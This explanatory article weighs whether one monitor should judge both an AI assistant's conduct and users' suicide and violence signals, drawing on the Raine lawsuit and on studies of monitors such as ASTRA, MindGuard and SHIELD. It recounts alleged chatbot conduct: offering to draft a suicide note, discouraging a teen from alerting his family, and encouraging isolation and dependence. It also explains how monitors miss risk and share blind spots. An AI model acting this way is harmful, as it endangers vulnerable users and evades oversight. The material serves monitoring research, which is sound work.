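# Should one monitor watch both an AI assistant's conduct and its users' danger signals?

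## The two jobs of a conversation monitor and what combining them can mean

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT holds many conversations that no human at the company reads. To find the few that need attention, companies use monitors, which are software or people that read conversations and raise an alert when they find something they were instructed to look for. A monitor is usually a classifier, a model that scores each message or conversation for how likely it is to contain, say, self-harm content. The assistant writes replies to the user, and the monitor evaluates their exchange. The two are separate, so a company can change either one without changing the other.

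A monitor can have two jobs. The first, conduct monitoring, checks whether the assistant's replies are harmful, dishonest, inappropriate or inadequate. For example, if a user asks whether two common medicines are safe together and the assistant cites a reassuring study that does not exist, a conduct monitor should raise an alert about that reply, no matter who asked.

The other job is to look for danger signals, meaning anything in a user's messages that suggests a risk of serious harm to the user or others. Suppose a user who has been getting help with a cover letter writes, "None of this matters, I won't be here in March anyway." The assistant has done nothing wrong, so the alert is about the user. The message is a crisis disclosure, a danger signal in which the user says, openly or indirectly, that they are in acute distress or suicidal.

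Both jobs involve reading the same conversations, so giving them to one monitor seems like an obvious way to save work. Whether it is a good idea depends a lot on what "one monitor" means, because people use the phrase for quite different designs.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of using ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their original *Complaint* (2025) is stamped as filed on August 26, 2025.

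The later *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and uploaded image for categories such as self-harm and violence. It says the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that the user was 16 and called the assistant his "primary lifeline".

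According to the complaint, ChatGPT's replies got worse over the same months. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and offered their chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you". When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it replied that he did not owe them survival, then offered to draft a suicide note. On the last night, it answered technical questions about his preparations. The final photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk. No flag ever stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

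The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by the boy and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but the paragraph that gives the 377 flags does not state whose messages were flagged. This matters to a monitor's designer, perhaps more than to the court, because a flag on the user's message is a reason to get him help, while a flag on the assistant's message is a reason to block the reply and find out what went wrong.

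OpenAI denies that it is to blame. Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, reported the company's position that the death resulted from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, and that he should not have used it without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. Its lawyers also argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of chats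 that need more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was ignoring the worst facts, including that ChatGPT had steered Adam away from telling his parents.

The flags and the replies are still allegations, because none of these cases has reached a verdict. *Order Re* (2026), a California court order on coordinating the suits, lists Raine among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still in court on December 1, 2026.

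The two accounts can both be true, because an assistant can point someone to a helpline a hundred times and still produce a handful of terrible replies. A monitor that averaged its scores over the whole history might well have rated the assistant's conduct as acceptable.

### Four cases

The user may or may not be in danger, and the assistant may or may not be at fault. These four cases each call for a different response.

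| | Assistant not at fault | Assistant at fault |
|---|---|---|
| User not in danger | Raise no alert. | Block or correct the reply and log the fault for the people who maintain the assistant. Do not treat the user as a person at risk. |
| User in danger | Get the user help, the most urgent cases first. The assistant needs no repair. | Help the user first, by a route that does not run through the assistant. Then treat the reply as a fault. |

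Nearly all conversations belong in the top left cell, where the monitor should raise no alert. An alert there is a false alarm that wastes a reviewer's time and may show a private conversation to a stranger for no reason.

A user can be in danger even when every reply from the assistant is acceptable. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describe users who deteriorate over days or weeks without any overtly unsafe output from the chatbot. They sleep less, withdraw from other people, and use the chatbot compulsively. A conduct monitor could work perfectly and still raise no alert about such a person. The user needs triage, which means sorting cases by urgency, and sometimes escalation, which means passing the case to a person or body that can act.

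The opposite mistake is less serious but still bad. If the assistant is rude to a cheerful user and the alert goes to a crisis team, the team may send the user a worried message about their welfare.

The case with both problems is harder than the other two combined. The assistant itself usually helps a distressed user by suggesting a helpline. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the Raine filing, says the company trains ChatGPT to do this. It also acknowledges that the training can degrade in long conversations, so ChatGPT may give the hotline at the first mention of suicide but much later give an answer that breaks the rules. Once the assistant has failed in this way, the monitor needs another way to reach the user, such as a fixed message outside the assistant's control or a human being.

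The family's account puts Raine in this last cell. OpenAI's account puts him closer to the bottom left, as a user in serious danger whose assistant kept telling him to get help. The two sides disagree about the assistant's conduct but hardly at all about the danger Raine was in, since OpenAI's own defence relies on his history of suicidal thoughts. An alert about the user would have been right on either account, but only a check on the assistant's replies could show which account is true.

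Each cell describes a stretch of conversation, and people move between cells. A fault by the assistant can also create the danger, such as when a chatbot confirms a frightened user's delusion. Faults and danger are therefore not independent, and a designer should not estimate how often they coincide by multiplying their separate rates.

Before anyone can label a reply as good or bad, someone also has to settle what counts as "at fault", and that is in dispute. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusal on self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". If that is right, a monitor that checked replies against the company's rules would have passed an assistant for staying in a conversation that the family thinks it should have ended. Morrin and colleagues, by contrast, compare a hard refusal to a therapist walking out of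 the room. They cite research on psychotherapy and crisis lines in which abrupt endings are associated with worse outcomes, though they acknowledge that none of it proves any particular chatbot rule harmful.

### Faults that exist only relative to the user

Some replies are wrong no matter who receives them. If an assistant lies about what it has done, a reader can call that a fault without knowing anything about the user, though checking the facts may take work. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested ASTRA, a monitor for mental health chatbots. Two of ASTRA's categories for the chatbot's side cover faults of this kind, namely flirting and rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks. Judging them doesn't depend on the user's state of mind, though it depends a little on the product. Flirting may be acceptable from some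 general-purpose assistants, but it never is from a therapy tool.

Two other ASTRA categories cover replies that encourage a user's thoughts of harming themselves or others, or that fail to respond to those thoughts appropriately. In these categories, a reply may be wrong only because of what the user said. "That sounds tough. Regular sleep and exercise can really help" is a decent answer to someone having a dull week, but a serious failure as an answer to a suicidal message.

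Factual answers can fail in the same way. Morrin and colleagues reproduce a test prompt in which a user mentions losing their job and then asks a factual question about local landmarks, whose answer could help with a suicide plan. GPT-5 simply answered the question. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child safety practitioners discussed a nearly identical case in which a teenager had mentioned failing a test some turns earlier. The study concludes that whether a reply is harmful depends on more than the prompt and the reply. Its participants also disagreed about which replies were harmful, which is a problem for training a monitor on expert labels. The study's practical suggestion was that the chatbot could ask the user for context instead of guessing.

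In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators who knew the user's background rated replies less safe than evaluators who did not, especially for highly vulnerable users. Including more realistic amounts of that background in the user's prompt improved the replies slightly but did not close the gap. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes four real conversations that drop from the top safety score to the bottom once the judge receives the user's accumulated profile. Some of the replies were generic advice that was wrong for that particular person. Others sounded supportive but went to users whose profiles recorded acute mental-health vulnerability. Four illustrative cases don't show how common this is, but a drop across the entire scale is hard to attribute to noise.

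A conduct monitor that reads only the assistant's replies can catch flirting but will miss an inadequate answer to a crisis disclosure. To catch that, it has to read the user's messages and estimate how much danger the user is in, which is part of the job of monitoring users for danger signals.

Detecting a user's danger signals depends less on seeing the other side of the conversation than judging the assistant's conduct does, because most danger signals are clear from the user's own words. But a monitor that reads only the user's messages would miss the danger in a "yes" if the assistant had just asked whether they were thinking of hurting themselves.

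A monitor that reads both sides of a conversation still cannot observe the user's actual state. Morrin and colleagues warn that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. A monitor that looks for danger signals will therefore miss people in danger who show none.

### Five things to share and four ways to arrange them

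Both jobs need the same text, but they don't necessarily need the same alarm. Someone who proposes one monitor may be proposing to share any of five things.

- The text read. Both jobs get the same messages. This could mean the latest exchange, the whole conversation, or the user's history over months.
- The model. The same software makes both judgements.
- The alarm. There is one score and one alert, which tells the recipient to look at a conversation without telling them whether the user or the assistant is the problem.
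- The review queue. The same people work through both kinds of alert in one list, even though judging a policy breach and judging a suicide risk take different training.
- The stored records. Both kinds of alert go into one database with one set of access rules. A log of the assistant's faults is an engineering record. A log of danger signals is a list of people in distress.

A company can share some of these and keep the others apart. OpenAI's August 2025 post describes classifiers that automatically block bad replies, and a separate process in which human reviewers look at users who seem to be planning to harm others. The post does not specify whether the two use the same software.

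Four arrangements cover most of the sensible combinations. In the table, the threshold is the estimated probability above which a monitor raises an alert.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the two jobs share |
|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | One model gives one score for "something is wrong here", with one threshold. | Text, model and alarm, and in practice the queue and records as well |
| One reader with two outputs | One model reads the conversation and gives two scores, one for danger to or from the user and one for the assistant's conduct. Each has its own threshold. | Text and model; queue and records are a free choice |
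| Two separate monitors | Each job has its own model and its own alarm. | Nothing by necessity; they may still read the same text |
| Cascade | One monitor reads everything, and its alert triggers the other. | The part of the text that the first monitor passes on |

The single alarm is the crudest design because it gives the same alert for three of the four cases, so a reviewer has to work out which one occurred. ASTRA is an example of one reader with separate outputs. It uses one language model to read a transcript and produce eight outputs, rather than the table's two, covering four categories of user behaviour and four of chatbot behaviour.

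In a cascade, either monitor can run first. The natural version starts with a danger-signal monitor that uses little compute, and runs a slower conduct check whenever a user seems to be at risk, since that is when an inadequate reply does most harm. But the conduct check never runs on conversations the first monitor misses. If the first monitor had scored only Adam Raine's last photograph, and given it the 0% that the complaint reports, it would not have triggered the conduct check. If it had also used the flags from the previous months, there would have been ample grounds to trigger the check. This kind of cascade also needs another way to send some conversations to the conduct check, because an assistant can lie to or flirt with a user who is in no danger.

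### The basic measures

An example with assumed numbers helps explain the terms needed to compare these arrangements. In it, 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a crisis disclosure. The monitor raises an alert on 8 of those 10 and on 50 of the other 990.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis disclosure | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No crisis disclosure | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

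The base rate is the share of conversations in which the event occurs, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the monitor catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two are misses. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag, here 940 of 990, or about 95%. The remaining 50 are false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real, here 8 of 58, or about 14%.

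Six of every seven alerts are false, even though the monitor classifies 95% of harmless conversations correctly, because harmless conversations far outnumber the rest. If this monitor were the first stage of a cascade, the conduct check would never receive the two missed conversations.

Raising the threshold generally cuts false alarms and adds misses. In the Raine case, a threshold of 50% would have produced 181 alerts, and one of 90% would have produced 23. Those scores measured confidence that a message contained self-harm content, not the probability that its author would come to harm. The hundreds of flagged messages in that case also came from one user, so the base rate per message can differ greatly from the base rate per user.

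ASTRA's results show why the base rate belongs next to any claim of accuracy. Three clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations, and ASTRA found every one in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value were all 100%. The same reader caught only 74% of the chatbot's inadequate responses to self-harm, so being good at one job did not make it equally good at the other. (It did worse still, at 68%, on rude remarks, which do not depend on the user's state, so the dependence cannot be the whole explanation.)

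The width of the confidence intervals suggests that about a fifth of those conversations contained signs of self-harm, far more than the 1% in the invented count. The interval around the perfect specificity extends down to 95%, the figure used in that count. With that specificity and a base rate of 1%, even a monitor with perfect sensitivity would be wrong in about five of every six alerts, and Szoke's data cannot rule that out.

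## Building the detector: one model for both speakers or one for each

A monitor can only look for what someone has defined. Danger in a user is much easier to define than a bad reply by the assistant, which helps explain most of the published results.

### Defining danger and defining a bad reply

The health technology company Verily built a filter that reads users' messages and looks for eight types of crisis: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviour, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others. Clinicians already watch for these, and the law often obliges them to report them, according to Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. To test the filter, the team had language models write 1,800 messages, half of them crises, and two clinicians labelled each one as a crisis or not. The clinicians agreed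 almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect.)

The messages were easy to tell apart without clinical training, though. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, and the harmless ones concerned things like appointments, insurance and lab results.

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) used fewer labels on harder material. Its monitor, from the digital health company Sword Health, sorts user messages into safe, self-harm and harm to others. The two kinds of harm are separate because a therapist's duties differ. A therapist works out a safety plan with a suicidal client, while a credible threat against someone else can create a legal duty to protect that person. The safe category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and figures of speech such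 as "I'm drowning in work". Three psychologists gave the same label to 94.4% of messages, but almost every message was safe, so they would have agreed most of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa discounts chance agreement, was only 0.57.

There is no comparable short list for bad replies. ASTRA has four categories of chatbot fault. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) has five: encouraging over-attachment, violating consent or boundaries, joining in abusive or illegal roleplay, manipulating users into staying, and reinforcing their isolation. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) has six, including "empathy fatigue", in which replies become more mechanical as the conversation goes on. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lists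 nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones, and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scores 13 dimensions. Most of these include some failure to respond to a crisis, but otherwise the lists differ.

Some of the definitions cannot apply to a single reply. Chandra and colleagues describe a "validation spiral", in which a user expresses hopelessness, the chatbot says this is understandable, the user goes further, and the chatbot validates that too. By the twelfth turn or so, the user is more hopeless than at the start. Each reply looks kind when read alone, so a monitor that labels replies one by one would pass them all.

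Experts also disagree more about replies. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to users in serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Verily's 0.99, because the people, the material and the measure all differ. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to MindGuard, offers a better comparison because the same five psychologists judged both speakers. Their alpha was 0.79 on whether a simulated conversation was safe, involved self-harm or involved harm to others, 0.43 on whether the chatbot had escalated properly, and 0.30 on whether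 it had preserved rapport. The figures for replies are based on only 74 conversations, but the interval for escalation (0.32 to 0.53) is still well below the one for danger (0.73 to 0.84).

Danger labels also become less reliable when the question is more exact. When those psychologists were asked which message first showed the risk, their answers were more than one turn apart in a quarter of the unsafe conversations. Conduct labels can be fairly reliable on well-chosen examples. Chandra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 for their six categories, based on 150 segments they had picked to illustrate those categories.

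So a danger detector can start from labels that experts mostly agree on, while part of a conduct detector's measured error will come from disagreement among the people who label conduct. This is a reason to keep two separate outputs even if one model produces both, because a merged "unsafe" label would mix fairly solid judgements with contested ones.

### ASTRA, the closest test of a combined monitor

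ASTRA gives OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat a transcript and a single prompt, and the model returns eight yes-or-no answers. Szoke and his co-authors had to replace the hosting service's standard content filter with a custom one that let violent and risk-related language through. Anyone who builds a monitor on a commercial model will probably face the same problem, since a general safety filter may block the messages that the monitor has to read.

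The clinicians who wrote the 100 conversations made about half of them short (15 to 30 turns) and half long (31 to 60). They also tried to make half of the risk behaviour subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless. Two other people then coded every transcript using the same instructions ASTRA received, and a third person settled the 49 disagreements among 800 ratings.

| Speaker | What ASTRA looked for | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
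|---|---|---|---|
| User | Thoughts of self-harm | 1.00 (0.84–1.00) | 1.00 |
| User | Thoughts of harming others | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 0.98 |
| User | Flirting | 1.00 (0.79–1.00) | 0.98 |
| User | Using the tool for something else | 0.85 (0.55–0.98) | 0.98 |
| Chatbot | Inadequate reply to thoughts of self-harm | 0.74 (0.54–0.90) | 1.00 |
| Chatbot | Inadequate reply to thoughts of harming others | 0.93 (0.68–1.00) | 0.99 |
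| Chatbot | Flirting | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 1.00 |
| Chatbot | Rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks | 0.68 (0.46–0.85) | 0.99 |

ASTRA did well on chatbots that flirted and on inadequate replies to thoughts of harming others, and less well on users who misused the tool. Its results therefore don't quite show that it is good at judging users and bad at judging chatbots. The two weak categories are both rather vague, because a coder has to decide how poor a reply must be before it counts.

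The published intervals imply that ASTRA caught all 21 users who showed signs of self-harm and 17 of 23 inadequate replies to such signs. Since there were more inadequate replies than at-risk users, the coders must have marked the chatbot's reply as a failure in at least two transcripts without marking the user as at risk. Perhaps the chatbot raised self-harm unprompted, or the coders were inconsistent. Either way, a cascade that checked the chatbot's conduct only after a correct self-harm alert would have skipped those transcripts.

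ASTRA made at least one mistake in 22 of the 100 transcripts, so its errors were not concentrated in a few conversations. Counting only the four categories about self-harm and harm to others, it made at least one mistake in 9 transcripts.

Halfway through, the team changed the prompt. A coder had noticed a chatbot responding badly to possible harm to a child, so the team extended the category on harming others to cover the abuse or neglect of minors. They then ran the new prompt on the other 50 transcripts. Sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.55 for rude remarks and from 1.00 to 0.89 for flirting by the chatbot. It hardly changed for inadequate replies to self-harm (0.75 to 0.73), and rose from 0.88 to 1.00 in the extended category.

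This evidence is too thin to show that adding instructions for one task could make a model worse at another, which would be a worry for anyone planning a combined monitor. The two prompts ran on different transcripts, so the second batch may have been harder. The rudeness category fell from 11 of 14 to 6 of 11, but a gap at least that large would appear nearly four times in ten if the prompts were equally good. The model's answers also vary from run to run, as Szoke acknowledges. Running both prompts several times on all 100 transcripts would have been cheap and would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

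The study's bigger gap is that it had no control, because Szoke did not also run one prompt for users and another for chatbots. ASTRA therefore shows that one model can do both jobs tolerably on conversations written for testing, but not whether two models would do them better.

### Monitors that judge one speaker

MindGuard and Verily's filter assess only users. Two other systems monitor assistants: SHIELD, which Ben-Zion and colleagues built to supervise companion chatbots, and EmoGuard, which sits between a user and a role-playing character. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoGuard.

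| Monitor | Whose behaviour it targets | What it reads | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | User | One user message, without context | A prompted GPT model decides whether there is a crisis, then names the type |
| MindGuard | User | The latest user message and everything both speakers wrote before it | Two small language models that the team trained on synthetic therapy conversations |
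| SHIELD | Assistant | One user message and the reply to it | A general language model with a prompt listing five kinds of fault; it adds a warning message when it finds one |
| EmoGuard | Assistant | The conversation, every three turns | Three modules examine the user's emotions, the user's reasoning and the direction of the dialogue; a fourth sends advice to the chatbot |

On its own 1,800 messages, Verily's filter had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. On 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, sensitivity was nearly as high, at 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859. That is roughly the drop one would expect, because the harmless messages in Verily's set were about insurance and those in NVIDIA's were not. OpenAI's general moderation model caught only 42% of the crises in the Verily set and 88% in the NVIDIA set. Much of that difference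 probably arises because OpenAI's categories do not cover all of Verily's crisis types.

MindGuard used a more realistic test, in which ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot. The conversations contained 1,134 user messages, about 42 of them unsafe. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger model wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose guard model of the same size, flagged 6.6%. With so few unsafe messages, each one changes the measured sensitivity by more than two percentage points, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the general pattern.

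A monitor of this kind can improve the assistant's conduct without judging it. Farinhas and colleagues simulated 725 conversations in which a patient brings up a crisis partway through. When MindGuard flagged a message, the system instructed the chatbot to treat it as a safety matter. With one chatbot, GLM-4.6, the share of conversations that continued as if nothing had happened fell from 25.1% to 7.6%, and the share in which the chatbot engaged harmfully fell from 13.7% to 3.3%.

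Areias and colleagues added a slower model that double-checks each flag and a clinical protocol for the chatbot to follow, and had psychologists mark the results. The estimated chance of a proper escalation rose from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% with Qwen3.5, an open model. For whole conversations, the detector had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85, but in 55 of 264 unsafe conversations it raised its first flag at least two turns after the psychologists did. Even with the protocol, more than one escalation in ten was still not right, and a monitor that checks only users cannot detect those failures.

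SHIELD is the clearest example of a conduct monitor. Ben-Zion and colleagues put 100 prompts to five language models, and one psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable replies inappropriate. With full definitions of the five faults in its instructions, SHIELD caught 38 of those (59%) and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate replies. It caught 47% of the inappropriate replies when the instructions gave only brief keywords, and 30% when they gave only the category names. Changing the underlying model also affected the results, and Llama Guard 4, a guard model built to catch overtly harmful content, caught none of the inappropriate replies.

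EmoGuard is an awkward case because it monitors the user in order to correct the assistant. Qiu and colleagues tested it on simulated patients who filled in a depression questionnaire before and after talking to a character. When the character was a domineering chief executive, 9.4% of patients got worse by a clinically meaningful amount without EmoGuard, and none did with it. When the character was a demon, the figure fell from 4.2% to zero. These results are encouraging, but they come from GPT-4o simulating depressed patients. EmoGuard gives advice and does not raise alerts, so the study reports no sensitivity or specificity, and a company could not use it as it stands to find conversations that need a human.

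ASTRA's 74% on inadequate replies is no lower than the scores of the dedicated conduct detectors. SHIELD scored 59%, and the separate failure detector in *TherapyProbe* caught 74% of failures to respond to an escalating crisis and 61% of cases of empathy fatigue. The tests differ too much to rank the detectors, but there is no sign in them that also judging users made ASTRA worse at judging chatbots. Its errors are more likely due to the difficulty of judging replies.

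### Has anyone compared joint and separate models?

One model can work for both speakers on a related pair of tasks. Guard models such as Llama Guard check whether a user's request is harmful and whether the reply is. *WildGuard* (2024) trained one model to label harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, and a separate model for each task on the same data. The combined model did better than the separate ones on every test except one refusal test.

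This is the best evidence that sharing a model need not reduce accuracy and may improve it, but it applies only partly here. A request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that supplies them are about the same thing, so training on one plausibly helps the model detect the other. A suicidal message and a bland reply to it may have nothing in common.

Even a harmful prompt does not reliably predict a harmful reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven models and found that at least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe. Guards that saw the reply scored up to 0.885 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while guards that saw only the prompt scored 0.05 to 0.51. A company that monitored only its users would therefore know very little about how its assistant had replied.

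More recent guards still treat checking prompts and checking replies as distinct tasks. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, reports results on five collections of prompts and four of replies. Separate scores are useful to a buyer, but a buyer can't tell from them whether two models would have done better than one.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of joint and separate monitors for users' danger signals and assistants' inadequate replies. A team could do this without much difficulty by running the same model on one set of transcripts, labeled for both speakers, first with a joint prompt and then with two separate prompts, and repeating each run enough times to average out the randomness. Until someone does, the choice rests on arguments, three of which are most common.

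### Judging a reply requires reading the user

The best argument for one model is that a conduct monitor has to estimate the user's danger anyway. A second model would repeat that work, using extra compute, and might reach a different answer.

The premise holds for inadequate replies to a crisis. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), the judge even received a description of the user's circumstances and the outcome the scenario was leading to. A live monitor has to infer the user's situation from the conversation alone.

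But this is an argument for sharing the text, which two models can do. Having one model make both judgements at once also risks letting the assistant's reply bias the judgement of the user's message. When Farinhas and colleagues had psychologists rate each user message, they prevented this by hiding the chatbot's reply until the rating was in. A model that reads a finished transcript has no such protection. A reply that includes a helpline number can make the message before it look like a crisis, and a breezy reply can make the same message look harmless. The second error is more dangerous, because the monitor could miss a user in crisis whose message the assistant didn't take seriously, which is the failure it exists to catch. Nobody appears to have measured how large this effect is in practice.

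The two judgements are also best made at different times. A danger score is most useful before the assistant answers, since it can then change the answer, as it did in the MindGuard experiments. A conduct check needs at least some of the reply, but not all of it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, guards that had read about a third of a reply reached 85 to 95% of their full score. So even a company that uses one model for both judgements would do well to call it twice, first on the user's message and the history, and then on the reply. The second call should include the conversation as well as the danger score, because the model can't detect a wrong score from the score alone.

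### A shared model shares its blind spots

Suppose a user writes "I'm ready to go home", meaning that they are ready to die, and the assistant wishes them a safe journey. A model that takes the message literally misses the danger. The same misreading makes it miss the problem with the reply, which would be fine if the user were only going home.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, a user is in danger and the assistant replies inadequately. Suppose also that the danger monitor misses 3% of these conversations and the conduct monitor misses 26%, which is ASTRA's miss rate for inadequate replies to self-harm. If the misses are unrelated, both monitors miss about 8 conversations (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.26). If the conduct monitor misses every conversation that the danger monitor misses, both miss 30.

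| Outcome, per 1,000 conversations with both problems | Misses unrelated | Misses overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors miss it | 8 | 30 |
| Only the danger monitor misses it | 22 | 0 |
| Only the conduct monitor misses it | 252 | 230 |
| Both monitors catch it | 718 | 740 |

Complete overlap nearly quadruples the number of conversations that neither output flags. The sensitivities are the same in both columns, 97% for danger and 74% for conduct, so a company that tests each output separately can't tell which column describes its detector. To find out, it has to count the conversations that both outputs missed.

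The table also shows a limit to the argument. The two monitors cannot both miss more conversations than the better one misses alone, so the joint miss rate is at most 3%, however much the models have in common. If their misses overlap completely, reducing the danger monitor's miss rate from 3% to 1% would cut joint misses from 30 to 10 per 1,000 conversations, while making its errors independent of the conduct monitor's would cut them to 8. Reducing the miss rate would do more good only if the overlap were partial. In practice the two are about equally worthwhile. The 3% may be optimistic. With the 8% miss rate that Areias and colleagues found, both monitors would miss about 2% of conversations if their misses were unrelated and up to 8% if they were not.

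The argument applies only when the user is in danger and the assistant has also replied badly. If the assistant has replied well, a conduct monitor should flag nothing, so it provides no backup for the danger monitor, whether or not the two share a model.

A combined judge that misses a danger signal can also inflate the chatbot's score. Liao and colleagues had one model, GPT-5.4, rate the user's risk at each turn and then the chatbot's awareness of that risk. A chatbot counts as having recognised the risk if it did so in at least 60% of the turns where risk was present. If the judge overlooks the risk in a turn, the calculation leaves out that turn, including any failure by the chatbot to notice the risk. Six experts reviewed the definitions behind these ratings and mostly approved of them, but they did not check the ratings themselves, so it is unknown how often this happened.

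The only evidence on overlapping misses from real users comes from Slingshot AI's study of its own mental health chatbot, Ash, which has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself is supposed to detect risk and offer crisis resources. A classifier running in parallel reads only the user's text and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects risk. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and four colleagues ran a separate AI judge over 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six researchers were Slingshot employees. The judge flagged 800 conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-harm, and the live classifier had caught 456 of those, or 57%.

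That figure comes from Slingshot itself, and it is not a sensitivity, because an AI judge had only suspected risk in the 800 cases. Clinicians reviewed the 344 that the classifier missed and found real risk in only 80. Nobody reviewed the 456 that it caught. If all of those were real, the classifier caught about 85% of the real cases that the judge had flagged. If many were false alarms, it caught a smaller share. The judge's cut-off also changed between the two halves of the study.

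In 77 of the 80 confirmed misses, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway, so both layers failed in only three. One user had set up a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, while the chatbot recognised it and gave crisis resources. The two layers very likely differed here because they had different inputs.

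The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*, calls the results reassuring but points out that they are a lower bound, since no one knows what the judge missed. This matters for the blind-spot argument because a conversation that the judge, the classifier and the chatbot all misread would never have reached a clinician through the main audit. Stamatis and colleagues partly dealt with this by having clinicians read 600 conversations picked at random. Six involved real risk, and the chatbot had offered resources in all six, but six cases are too few to rule out much.

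Two separate models can still share blind spots. GLM-4.6 played the patients in MindGuard's training conversations, labelled those conversations, served as one of the chatbots in the simulated test and graded the test's results. If GLM-4.6 doesn't recognise some way of hinting at suicide, MindGuard will probably have learned not to recognise it either, and the test would not have shown this. A company that buys two monitors should ask how each was trained, because both may have learned from the same model.

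### Should a system be its own monitor?

Szoke cites the view that "a system cannot be its own safety monitor". On this view, people can talk an assistant out of its safety training with cleverly written messages, and the assistant then can't be trusted to judge the bad replies it gives. ASTRA therefore runs outside the chatbot it checks.

In Slingshot's results, though, the chatbot's own handling of risk caught 77 of the 80 cases that the outside classifier missed, so an assistant can be a very useful detector of danger in users. But it can't credibly certify its own replies. In the Raine case, if the complaint is accurate, a self-monitoring ChatGPT would have been grading messages it had just sent.

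It's less clear that a separate copy of the same model has this problem. SHIELD happens to offer a small test, because its main version ran on Llama Scout, which was also one of the five models it supervised. It caught 6 of Llama Scout's 10 inappropriate replies (60%) and 32 of the other models' 54 (59%). Ten replies are weak evidence, but they show no sign of leniency. The supervising copy had its own instructions and saw one exchange at a time, so no long conversation had weakened its judgment.

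The principle requires the monitor to be separate from the assistant, but it doesn't require separate monitors for danger and conduct, so none of this is an argument against giving one monitor both jobs. A company could satisfy the principle with a single monitor built on a different model from the assistant's. It could also run two monitors and still violate the principle, if the assistant served as both.

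## Setting alarm thresholds for events that differ in frequency and cost

Whether a company uses one model or two, each detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score that triggers an alert. The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, while the event's frequency largely determines what share of the alerts will be real.

### From costs to a threshold

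Suppose a monitor estimates the probability p that a message is a real crisis. Suppose also that it is well calibrated, meaning that one in ten of the messages it scores at 0.10 is a real crisis, and likewise for other scores.

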